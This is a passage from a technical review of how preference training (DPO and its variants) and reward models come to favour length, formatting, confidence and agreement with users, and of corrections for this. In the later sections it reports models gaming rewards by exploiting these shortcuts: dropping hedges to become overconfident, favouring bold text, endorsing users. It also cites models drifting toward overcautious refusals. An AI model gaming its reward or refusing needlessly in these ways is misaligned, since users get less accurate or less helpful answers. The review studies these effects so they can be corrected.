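The number of pairs is a less likely cause here than in Qian's experiment, since each run processed 128,000 pairs. A biased judge can't explain the failures, because no judge chose between the two answers. The most direct remaining explanation is the way the pairs were made, but pairs made in the same way had worked well before. Geng and colleagues' best pairs, from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, raised the average score of Tülu-3-8B-SFT from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for data from stronger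 models and a judge. They raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its original preference data. Lee and colleagues' reasoning model also learned about as much from two fixed weak models as from a much stronger one whose answers they had checked.

These successes were all in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but Curci and colleagues' models of that size did poorly. Larger models might still be able to learn from pairs that don't help smaller ones, since OLMo 2 7B gained 5 points and OLMo 2 1B gained less than one. However, the two groups used different data. In Geng and colleagues' best set, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), while Curci and colleagues' Qwen3 pairs heavily favoured longer answers. Part of the reason may be that Curci and colleagues discarded answers that reached the length limit. Geng and colleagues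 suspected that such answers had made their rejected answers longer.

Judged data can lean towards length as well. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a later model family, gives figures for both kinds of data before filtering. The chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs from fixed models, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs judged by GPT. Using a fixed pair of models therefore doesn't determine the length signal by itself, and using a judge doesn't necessarily remove it. Separating the effect of capacity from that of the data would require training OLMo 2 1B and 7B on the same pairs, with the learning rate tuned equally carefully for each, and then measuring how much of each model's reward is explained by length.

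## Changes to the loss and the data that reduce the shortcut

If models learn length in place of other qualities, a loss that no longer rewards length should give shorter and better answers. Researchers have tried changing how the loss calculates the margin and changing the preference pairs. Their results also help to test the explanations in the earlier sections, because removing a suspected cause should have an effect only if it was a cause.

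### A length term in the margin

Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and then repeated the derivation of DPO. The result is length-regularised DPO, or R-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\Big].$$

The added term discourages length, although its sign looks wrong for a penalty. When the chosen answer is longer, the term already accounts for part of the label, so widening the model's own margin reduces the loss by less. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a gap of 100 tokens, the pair's initial weight in the gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.27 if the chosen answer is longer and rises to 0.73 if it is shorter.

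A penalty of this size does much more than cancel the length signal in the data. In the end-of-answer illustration, the longer answer won 52 percent of the time with a gap of 100 tokens, so fitting the labels required a margin of 0.08. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.0008 would supply that margin without changing the ending probability. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.01 supplies a margin of 1, so the model has to offset it with a margin of −0.92. If the model could change only its ending probability (with $\beta = 0.1$), its average answer would shrink from 100 tokens to about 10.

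Park and colleagues saw nothing like that when they used this value on HH. The answers were still slightly longer than the reference model's, but far closer in length than with ordinary DPO. Training may have stopped well short of the lowest loss, or the models may have learned to include content that takes more words.

GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the chosen answers in the data. The penalty slightly raised win rates on HH and slightly lowered them on the Reddit summaries, but neither change was significant. The benefit was clearer at equal length. Penalised models with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary models with $\beta = 0.5$, but their win rates were higher by close to 20 percent on HH and 15 percent on the summaries. Their KL divergence from the reference model was also larger, and because the lengths were similar, the extra divergence came from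 something other than length.

Park and colleagues also followed two runs on HH over two passes through the data. Within the first tenth of the first pass, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of the answers, and its win rate peaked then. This is direct evidence that lengthening comes early in training, which measuring only a finished model's answers can't show. The penalised model's answers hardly grew, and its win rate rose throughout. By the end, its win rate was higher than the ordinary model's, its answers were almost half as long, and its KL divergence was less than 40 percent as large.

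Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO learns to use length quickly and then fails to learn more complex features. Gradient starvation is unlikely to be the reason, since length in HH would reduce the gradient on an independent feature by only about 3 percent. The ordinary model may instead have kept learning other qualities while its answers grew longer, which cancelled the benefit. The paper also gives $\alpha$ as 0.1 for this run, ten times the largest value in its other HH experiments. If that isn't a misprint, pairs in which the chosen answer was 100 tokens longer had almost no weight at the start of training.

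The penalty didn't prevent overoptimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues applied it to Pythia 2.8B on the summaries, the win rate still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, so length can't be the only cause of the decline. They say the penalty might even make overoptimisation worse.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MWPO*, object that the size of rewards varies between datasets and models, which makes an added term hard to set. They multiply each pair's loss by a weight instead:

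$$w_{\text{lc}} = \sigma\big(\lambda\,(|y_l| - |y_w|)\big).$$

This method is similar to the previous one. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a gap of 100 tokens, the weights are again 0.27 and 0.73. They turn odds of 52 to 48 for the longer answer into roughly 28 to 72, which corresponds to a margin of −0.92, as before. A model that could fit every pair freely would reach the same solution under either method, though training might proceed differently.

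Xu and colleagues combine this weight with another that favours pairs the model already ranks confidently. With both weights, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.8 percent, 8.7 points above DPO, and they report a 9.4 percent reduction in answer length.

### Averaging, discounting and sampling tokens

Other corrections change how the loss adds up an answer's tokens. Length-normalised DPO, the loss that Curci and colleagues used, divides each implicit reward by the answer's length, which makes the margin

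$$m = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Averages are much smaller than sums, so $\beta$ has to be larger. Curci and colleagues tried 5 and 10.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also drop the reference model and require the chosen answer to lead by a target margin $\gamma$:

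$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

Without a reference model, averaging the log-probability over the answer's tokens is essential. Long answers have low total log-probabilities, so a loss based on totals would force the model to inflate the probability of every long chosen answer. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the model wrote longer and worse answers. The argument for averaging is weaker for DPO, because subtracting the reference model's log-probability makes every margin start at zero.

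As described earlier, LD-DPO, from Liu, Bai and colleagues, discounts the tokens beyond the shorter answer's length, $\ell$:

$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \alpha\sum_{t=\ell+1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the penalty in R-DPO.

SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, picks $\ell$ tokens at random from the longer answer and ignores the rest:

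$$m = \beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})} - \beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})},$$

where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sampled positions, $\ell$ in each answer. Lu and colleagues prefer sampling because averaging smooths out differences between tokens. But the expected value of a random sample's sum is $\ell$ times the answer's average, so SamPO is close to length normalisation with some noise added.

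All these methods remove the advantage that a longer answer gets from having more terms in its sum. They don't stop a model from learning to end its answers later. Take two answers with 100 and 200 tokens before the end marker, and two possible effects of training. In one, the log-probability of every token rises by 0.02. In the other, the ending probability falls from 0.01 to 0.005, as in the earlier illustration. The table shows how far the longer answer's reward exceeds the shorter one's, assuming that LD-DPO discounts both models' log-probabilities in the same way:

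| Method | Every token more likely | Ending less likely |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| Length-normalised DPO, $\beta = 10$ | 0 | 0.034 |
| SamPO, $\beta = 0.1$ (expected value) | 0 | 0.035 |
| LD-DPO, $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| LD-DPO, $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0$ | 0 | 0.070 |

Averaging and sampling still reward a lower probability of ending the answer, because each answer contains one end marker and the penalty for making that marker less likely counts for less in a longer answer. LD-DPO rewards it even more than ordinary DPO, because the longer answer's end marker falls in the part that LD-DPO discounts, while the shorter answer's is counted in full.

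### Effects on length and quality

Liu, Bai and colleagues compared most of these methods on their six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table averages their results. Lengths and length-controlled win rates are for the set of 805 instructions, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Method | Length relative to DPO | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −17% | 19.7% | 6.59 |
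| DPO | – | 21.8% | 6.75 |
| R-DPO | −20% | 22.5% | 6.60 |
| SimPO | −8% | 21.7% | 6.66 |
| SamPO | −7% | 23.0% | 6.70 |
| LD-DPO | −22% | 25.4% | 6.90 |

Liu, Bai and colleagues report that LD-DPO shortens responses by 10 to 40 percent. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, most of the shortening came from lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5, and lowering it further made little difference to length.

SimPO and SamPO undid less than half of the lengthening caused by DPO, as one would expect if they left models free to end their answers later. LD-DPO also leaves them free to do this, yet it shortened answers the most. One possible reason is that its formula defines the discount only for the trained model. If the reference model's log-probabilities are not discounted, the discount raises the longer answer's reward from the start, much as Park and colleagues' term does. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and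 an average log-probability of −1 per token, it adds 0.05 per extra token, the same as the penalty that Liu, Bai and colleagues used for R-DPO.

That penalty is so strong that a chosen answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a weight of 0.007. R-DPO therefore learned little from such pairs, which may explain its low MT-Bench score. Liu, Bai and colleagues also tried ten values of $\alpha$ for their own method, LD-DPO, but report a single setting for R-DPO and SimPO, so some of LD-DPO's lead may come from tuning.

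Pairs with a longer chosen answer and pairs with a longer rejected answer seem to matter about equally for verbosity, as the derivatives with respect to log-probabilities implied. This conflicts with their claim that verbosity arises mainly from the first kind. If it did, discounting only chosen answers should account for most of the shortening. In their experiment on Llama3-8B-Instruct, discounting only chosen answers shortened the average answer by 41 tokens, while discounting only rejected answers shortened it by 42 and discounting both by 85.

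Meng and colleagues, who developed SimPO, report length-controlled win rates of 21.5 percent for SimPO, 17.4 for R-DPO and 15.1 for DPO on a Mistral base model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO's answers were less than 1 percent shorter than DPO's, and both were shorter than before training, so there was little lengthening to correct. On Gemma-2-9B, SimPO lengthened answers by 17 percent, even though its loss averages over tokens.

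*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the open model family mentioned earlier, compares DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model overall, and the developers used it for their final models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. This suggests that length normalisation improves quality, but it doesn't show that the improvement came from removing a preference for length.

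### Imitating the chosen answer

Qian had to correct the opposite problem, a 0.6-billion-parameter model whose essays had become too short because the judge's choices favoured brevity. His remedy was to add the chosen answer's average log-likelihood to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{w}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

DPO responds only to the difference between two answers, so it doesn't tie the model to the length of either. The added term does this by training the model to imitate the chosen answer, including where it ends. For a 200-token essay with $w = 0.1$, the term's push on the chosen answer's log-probability is only 1 percent of DPO's initial push. But DPO also pushes the rejected answer's log-probability down, which partly cancels its upward push on the chosen answer wherever the two essays are alike.

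Qian tried two weights on the 240 pairs that had reduced the median length to 75 characters. With $w = 0.3$, the essays recovered most of their lost length, but the gain in style disappeared, and Qian rejected the model. The gain probably disappeared because the chosen essays came from the original model, so imitating them strongly brings back its usual style.

With $w = 0.1$, the model kept its style. Its score for resemblance to speech reached 6.00, above the 3.67 of Qian's first run, and it stopped using the stock sentence patterns he was trying to remove. Length recovered less, though the median still at least doubled. The judge preferred its essays to the original model's 77 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the first run, but the two trained models were close to even when compared directly. The correction thus prevented the collapse in length, but the labels still reflected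 the judge's preference for brevity.

### Changing the pairs

Another approach is to remove the length signal from the data. Qian states that balancing lengths across the whole dataset didn't help, which he attributes to DPO learning from each pair separately. His run on essays matched to within 30 characters still shortened the output. However, length can remain predictive even when average lengths are equal, and Qian doesn't report how much of the signal remained after balancing. The failure of balancing therefore doesn't show that a more thorough correction would fail too.

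Curci and colleagues tried mixing generators, the models that write the answers, so that opposite tendencies could partly cancel. For their largest mixture, they sorted nine models into three tiers by scores on mathematics, instruction following and programming. They then paired answers from different tiers and labelled the one from the higher tier as chosen. A smaller mixture used seven models, ranked by size alone.

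The table shows the change in average benchmark score, in percentage points:

| Trained model | Single pairs (average) | Seven generators | Nine generators | Many models, with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The two smallest models gained the most from nine generators, but all four did better with the judged data. The improvement was also uneven across tasks, as Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.1 points on instruction following but lost about 3 points each on word problems and one of the programming tests.

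The mixture only partly cancels differences in habits between the tiers, because only the middle tier supplies both chosen and rejected answers. The top tier always supplies chosen answers and the bottom tier always supplies rejected ones, so about two thirds of any average difference in habits between those two tiers, including length, remains between chosen and rejected answers. Curci and colleagues don't report length gaps for the mixtures, and they used length-normalised DPO throughout, so the gains may have little to do with length.

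### Small models and room for other axes

Researchers have tried several of these corrections on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters:

| Correction | Models below 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| R-DPO | Pythia 2.8B |
| SamPO | Pythia 2.8B |
| Weighting pairs by length | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Length-normalised DPO | OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma 2 2B |
| Likelihood of the chosen answer | Qwen3-0.6B |
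| Mixing generators | Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma 2 2B |

The results for SimPO and LD-DPO described above all come from models with at least 7 billion parameters.

The corrections can change how a model uses its capacity, but they do not make it larger, give it more trainable parameters or make quality easier to recognise. The penalised models of Park and colleagues could use a larger KL budget without writing much longer answers, but the smaller $\beta$, rather than the penalty, provided that budget.

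Blocking length can still make a large difference to a model with little capacity. In the two-feature example with a budget of 3, length contributed 0.67 to the margin and quality 0.29, so the model ordered every pair by length and was right 68 percent of the time. With length blocked and the whole budget spent on quality, quality's contribution rises only to 0.30, but it now decides every pair and accuracy rises to 85 percent. The model has learned almost nothing new about quality, so a better score after a correction isn't evidence of such learning.

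The win rate of Park and colleagues' penalised model is better evidence of further learning, because it rose steadily over two passes through the data while the answers hardly grew. That result comes from a single run on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. If a smaller model can't recognise quality at all, it would choose no better than chance once it could no longer use length. Training several sizes of one model family with and without the same correction, then testing them on pairs of answers of equal length, would show whether small models learn more about quality or fall to chance.

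## What the model exploits once length is removed

A correction that blocks length leaves every other easy feature available. To see what a model might then learn, add formatting to the two-feature example. Suppose the chosen answer is the more heavily formatted one in 58 percent of pairs, independently of length and quality, and that formatting is as easy to act on as length. If training lowers the loss as far as each budget allows, the model orders the pairs as follows:

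| Budget | Length available | Length blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | By length (68% correct) | By formatting (58%) |
| 3 | By length (68%) | By quality (85%) |
| 10 | By quality (85%) | By quality (85%) |

When models can't use length, those with a budget above about 2.9 rank responses by quality. Removing length therefore helps the model with a budget of 3 but harms the one with a budget of 1, which replaces length with a worse predictor.

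Real data also give mixed answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, review an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths in their preference data before training reward models:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 62% | 73% |
| Correlation of reward with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
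| Correlation of reward with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, the model that no longer favoured length did little better than guessing, so it had learned almost nothing in its place. The Stack model still reached 62 percent, which means it used other features, though not necessarily the intended ones. On RLCD, balancing hardly weakened the link with length. The WebGPT result may not be typical, because another group's model lost only 3.2 points when they balanced the same dataset.

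### A length penalty and overconfidence

Lamparth and colleagues also tested what happens when a language model trains against a reward with a length penalty. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters, with a rank-32 adapter. The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to each prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and the researchers subtracted a penalty:

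$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}.$$

Each response lost $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8, and trained four models at each value with different random seeds. The tests included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and TriviaQA, which has general knowledge questions without answer options. Each TriviaQA response also included the model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be right.

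| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

With the strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$), the models became more confident and less accurate, and their confidence predicted less well whether they were right. These changes were all significant, but at $\lambda = 4$ they were small and uncertain. Training without a penalty barely changed confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

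Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias makes the model exploit another. They suggest that hedging takes words and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a model can reduce the length penalty and raise its score by leaving out hedges. They didn't directly test whether the trained models relied more on the reward for confidence.

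From $\lambda = 0$ to $\lambda = 8$, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy. An overly strong penalty could have caused this. Without the penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, partly because answers couldn't exceed 256 tokens during training. At $\lambda = 8$, the models wrote less than they had before training, so the penalty more than reversed the lengthening. The four runs at that setting also varied a lot, with a 95 percent confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 29 to 52 percent.

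The experiment covers one model size, one reward model and one set of prompts, so it can't show whether smaller models are more likely to replace one bias with another. Which bias replaces the original may also depend on the setup. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with the same kind of penalty drifted towards overcautious refusals, almost the opposite of overconfidence.

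### Why a fixed test set can miss the change

Researchers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. A language model trained with that reward writes different answers, in which length may relate differently to other features. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed only from the fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that changed another bias or reduced quality. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every answer in the set.

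Their proof uses a reward that is the sum of length, a second bias (confidence, say) and quality. The correction removes length. The three features are unrelated in the fixed set, so the correction looks perfect there. The effect on a trained model depends on how the features vary together in the reference model's answers. With $\beta = 1$, removing length changes average confidence and quality by minus their covariance with length:

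| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success, with a change in another bias |
| 0.5 | slightly above 0 | −0.5 | slightly negative | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The word "substitution" is misleading here, because confidence falls in the example given that name. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another bias as substitution, even a reduction. In this model, confidence rises only if the reference model's longer answers tend to be less confident, as one would expect if hedging makes them longer. The rise would then come from the answers being shorter, since the reward for confidence doesn't change.

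Agreement with the user could change in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty might therefore encourage endorsement, but in the GRPO runs it didn't significantly change how often models abandoned a correct answer when a user objected.

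The theorem assumes that the fixed set differs from the reference model's own answers. If the set consists of those answers, one can estimate the effect of training by giving high-reward answers more weight, though the estimate is unreliable when the trained model writes answers that the reference model rarely would. A more direct check is to measure quality and the other biases in answers from models trained with and without the correction. A second theorem, which follows almost directly from the definitions, shows that these measurements are enough to tell the outcomes apart, but it covers only the biases measured.

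Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published corrections, including several for DPO. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, though for two of them this appeared only in the review's own tests. Twelve others reported better answers but didn't measure enough other biases, and the remaining 13 didn't isolate or measure the effect on the quality of a trained model's answers. None had enough evidence to count as a success by the review's standard. That doesn't mean the corrections failed, since the standard is new and few researchers had measured other biases in their trained models' answers.

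One of the five is the length penalty of Park and colleagues. On the Reddit summaries with $\beta = 0.05$, it lowered the win rate from about 56 percent to about 45 percent. Park and colleagues called the difference insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. With 256 answers per model, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. But Park and colleagues tested a dozen settings with a penalty, so one difference of that size could be due to chance.

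### Reward models that now penalise length

Efforts to remove a preference for long responses can also create a preference for short ones. This may be why several newer reward models penalised long correct solutions in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test, while the older DeBERTa model favoured them.

Fein and colleagues' correction doesn't require retraining. They take a reward model's last hidden state for long correct solutions and for short ones, average each group, and scale the difference between the averages to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ inside the model that represents length. They then remove the part of every hidden state $h$ that lies along it:

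$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

This reduced both the preference for long solutions in DeBERTa and the preference for short ones in the newer models. On RewardBench 2, a general test set, the five models' average accuracy fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The rank correlation between reward and length on that set fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.27 to 0.31 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which Fein and colleagues give as an example of a newer model that overcorrects. The same model can therefore penalise extra words in mathematics and still tend to give longer answers higher rewards on a more varied set.

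Lamparth and colleagues compared this method with one by Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a curve to the relation between reward and length across many prompts and subtracts it from the reward. They had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. The curve seemed to work, as it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But the reward model chooses between answers to the same prompt, and there the correlations were:

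| Reward model | Uncorrected | Direction removed | Curve subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 |

Subtracting the curve made all three Skywork models favour shorter answers. On mathematics problems, the same method left all five models favouring longer ones.

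Removing the length direction brought every correlation closer to zero and improved the length-controlled win rate of the chosen answers for four of the five models. On mathematics, it raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, but nearly all the gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points, so removing their remaining length bias did little to help them recognise correct solutions.

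These reward models have other biases. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. Fein and colleagues could reduce this bias by removing a direction, but the same method couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with their right ones or causing other problems.

### Lists, bold text and emoji

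Formatting is another candidate to replace length. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted how often preferred and rejected answers contained lists or bold text. The AlpacaEval data in the table come from GPT-4's comparisons of many models' answers with a reference. Applying Curci and colleagues' formula to these counts gives the accuracy of judging by each feature alone:

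| Data | Who judged | Lists, preferred and rejected | Accuracy | Bold, preferred and rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Website users | 38.8%, 31.7% | 53.6% | 7.6%, 4.5% | 51.5% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 34.5%, 27.9% | 53.3% | 3.2%, 2.6% | 50.3% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 61.7%, 50.0% | 55.9% | 42.8%, 16.8% | 63.0% |

Lists predict the preferred answer better than bold text does in Arena and UltraFeedback, but bold text is the better predictor in AlpacaEval. These figures don't show that judges like the formatting itself, because stronger models may use more of it.

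Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of formatting by taking answers that contained a formatting feature, removing it and leaving the rest unchanged. They made 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased judge would prefer the formatted version about half the time.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
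| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| Zephyr-7B (implicit reward after DPO) | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |

The biases differ in strength and even in direction. OffsetBias is FsfairX after further training on data meant to reduce other biases. After this training, the preference for bold text was weaker, but the preference for lists had risen from 68.5 to 84 percent. One bias could have replaced another, although the extra training data might have favoured lists for some other reason.

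It takes very little data to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with lists or bold text from a filtered set of 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had the feature. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each mixture:

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
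| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.14 percent is only about 100 pairs. Their effect is less surprising given that only differences within a pair produce gradient. No pair in the filtered data differed in lists or bold text, so none counteracted the added pairs, which were all consistent with one another. A hundred such pairs might have much less effect in a dataset where many good answers have no lists.

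Which of the two features the model favours more also depends on the amount of data. With 0.14 percent, it favoured lists more than bold text, but with 0.70 percent it favoured bold text more. When the researchers added both in equal amounts, the model tended to favour bold text, so their combined test used twice as many pairs with lists as with bold text.

The bias can carry over to a language model. Zhang and colleagues had the biased reward models rank answers from Llama-3-8B-it, then paired the highest- and lowest-ranked answers for DPO. Training on these pairs made the model use the favoured formatting even more.

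### Correcting several shortcuts together

If blocking one shortcut makes room for another, it seems sensible to block several at once. Ye and colleagues do this with PRISM, a method for training reward models. They measure each answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and have GPT-4o score it for qualities such as sycophancy, which here means agreeing with or flattering the user. The loss then becomes

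$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\log\sigma(m - \lambda_1 K)\big] + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2.$$

Here $m$ is the margin and $\Phi_j$ is the measured value of feature $j$. $K$ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the two answers are alike on the measured features, so the model has to reach a larger margin on such pairs. The last term penalises any correlation between the reward and a feature.

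The change to the margin is small. Since $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, a pair's initial weight in the gradient rises from 0.50 to at most 0.525. The penalty on correlations probably has a larger effect. GPT-4o also scored answers for creativity and helpfulness. If the penalty covers those scores too, it could discourage qualities that raters meant to reward.

On RM-Bench, a test set that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers, the rewards from an 8-billion-parameter PRISM model had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. The model's average accuracy was the highest in the comparison, at 71.0 percent against 70.1 percent for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. But when style favoured the wrong answer, its accuracy was 46.9 percent, which is worse than guessing and about the same as the Skywork model's 46.6 percent. Five other models did better on these pairs, the best scoring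 53.0 percent.

PRISM could still rely on formatting, which RM-Bench varies along with length. Ye and colleagues don't include formatting among the features they describe. Correlations near zero across all answers could also hide a preference between answers to the same prompt, as they did with Huang and colleagues' curve. Either way, correcting several shortcuts didn't stop the model from choosing the wrong answer when that answer's style was more appealing.

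### Whether length is the easiest feature

The claim that small models learn length and little else assumes that length is the easiest feature to exploit. Unlike lists or emoji, length differs in almost every pair, but how well it predicts the preferred answer depends on the dataset. A simple rule about bold text is right 63 percent of the time in AlpacaEval, about as often as "the longer answer wins" is right in several preference datasets. The OLMo 2 pairs gave poor results despite having almost no length gap, which also suggests that other features can take the place of length.

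The easiest feature to exploit may also depend on the model. The two Skywork-Qwen reward models allow a limited comparison by size because their developers trained both in the same way. Before any correction, the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt was 0.088 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.065 for the 8-billion one, so length explained less than 1 percent of the variation in reward for either model. The two models differed much more when a user suggested a wrong answer. On questions that each model could otherwise judge correctly, the small model preferred the user's wrong answer 43 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the large one.

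The small model was also less likely to prefer the right answer when the user suggested it (84 percent against 96), so part of the difference may come from less reliable judgement rather than a stronger tendency to agree. Even so, the two models would have looked nearly alike on a test that measured only length.
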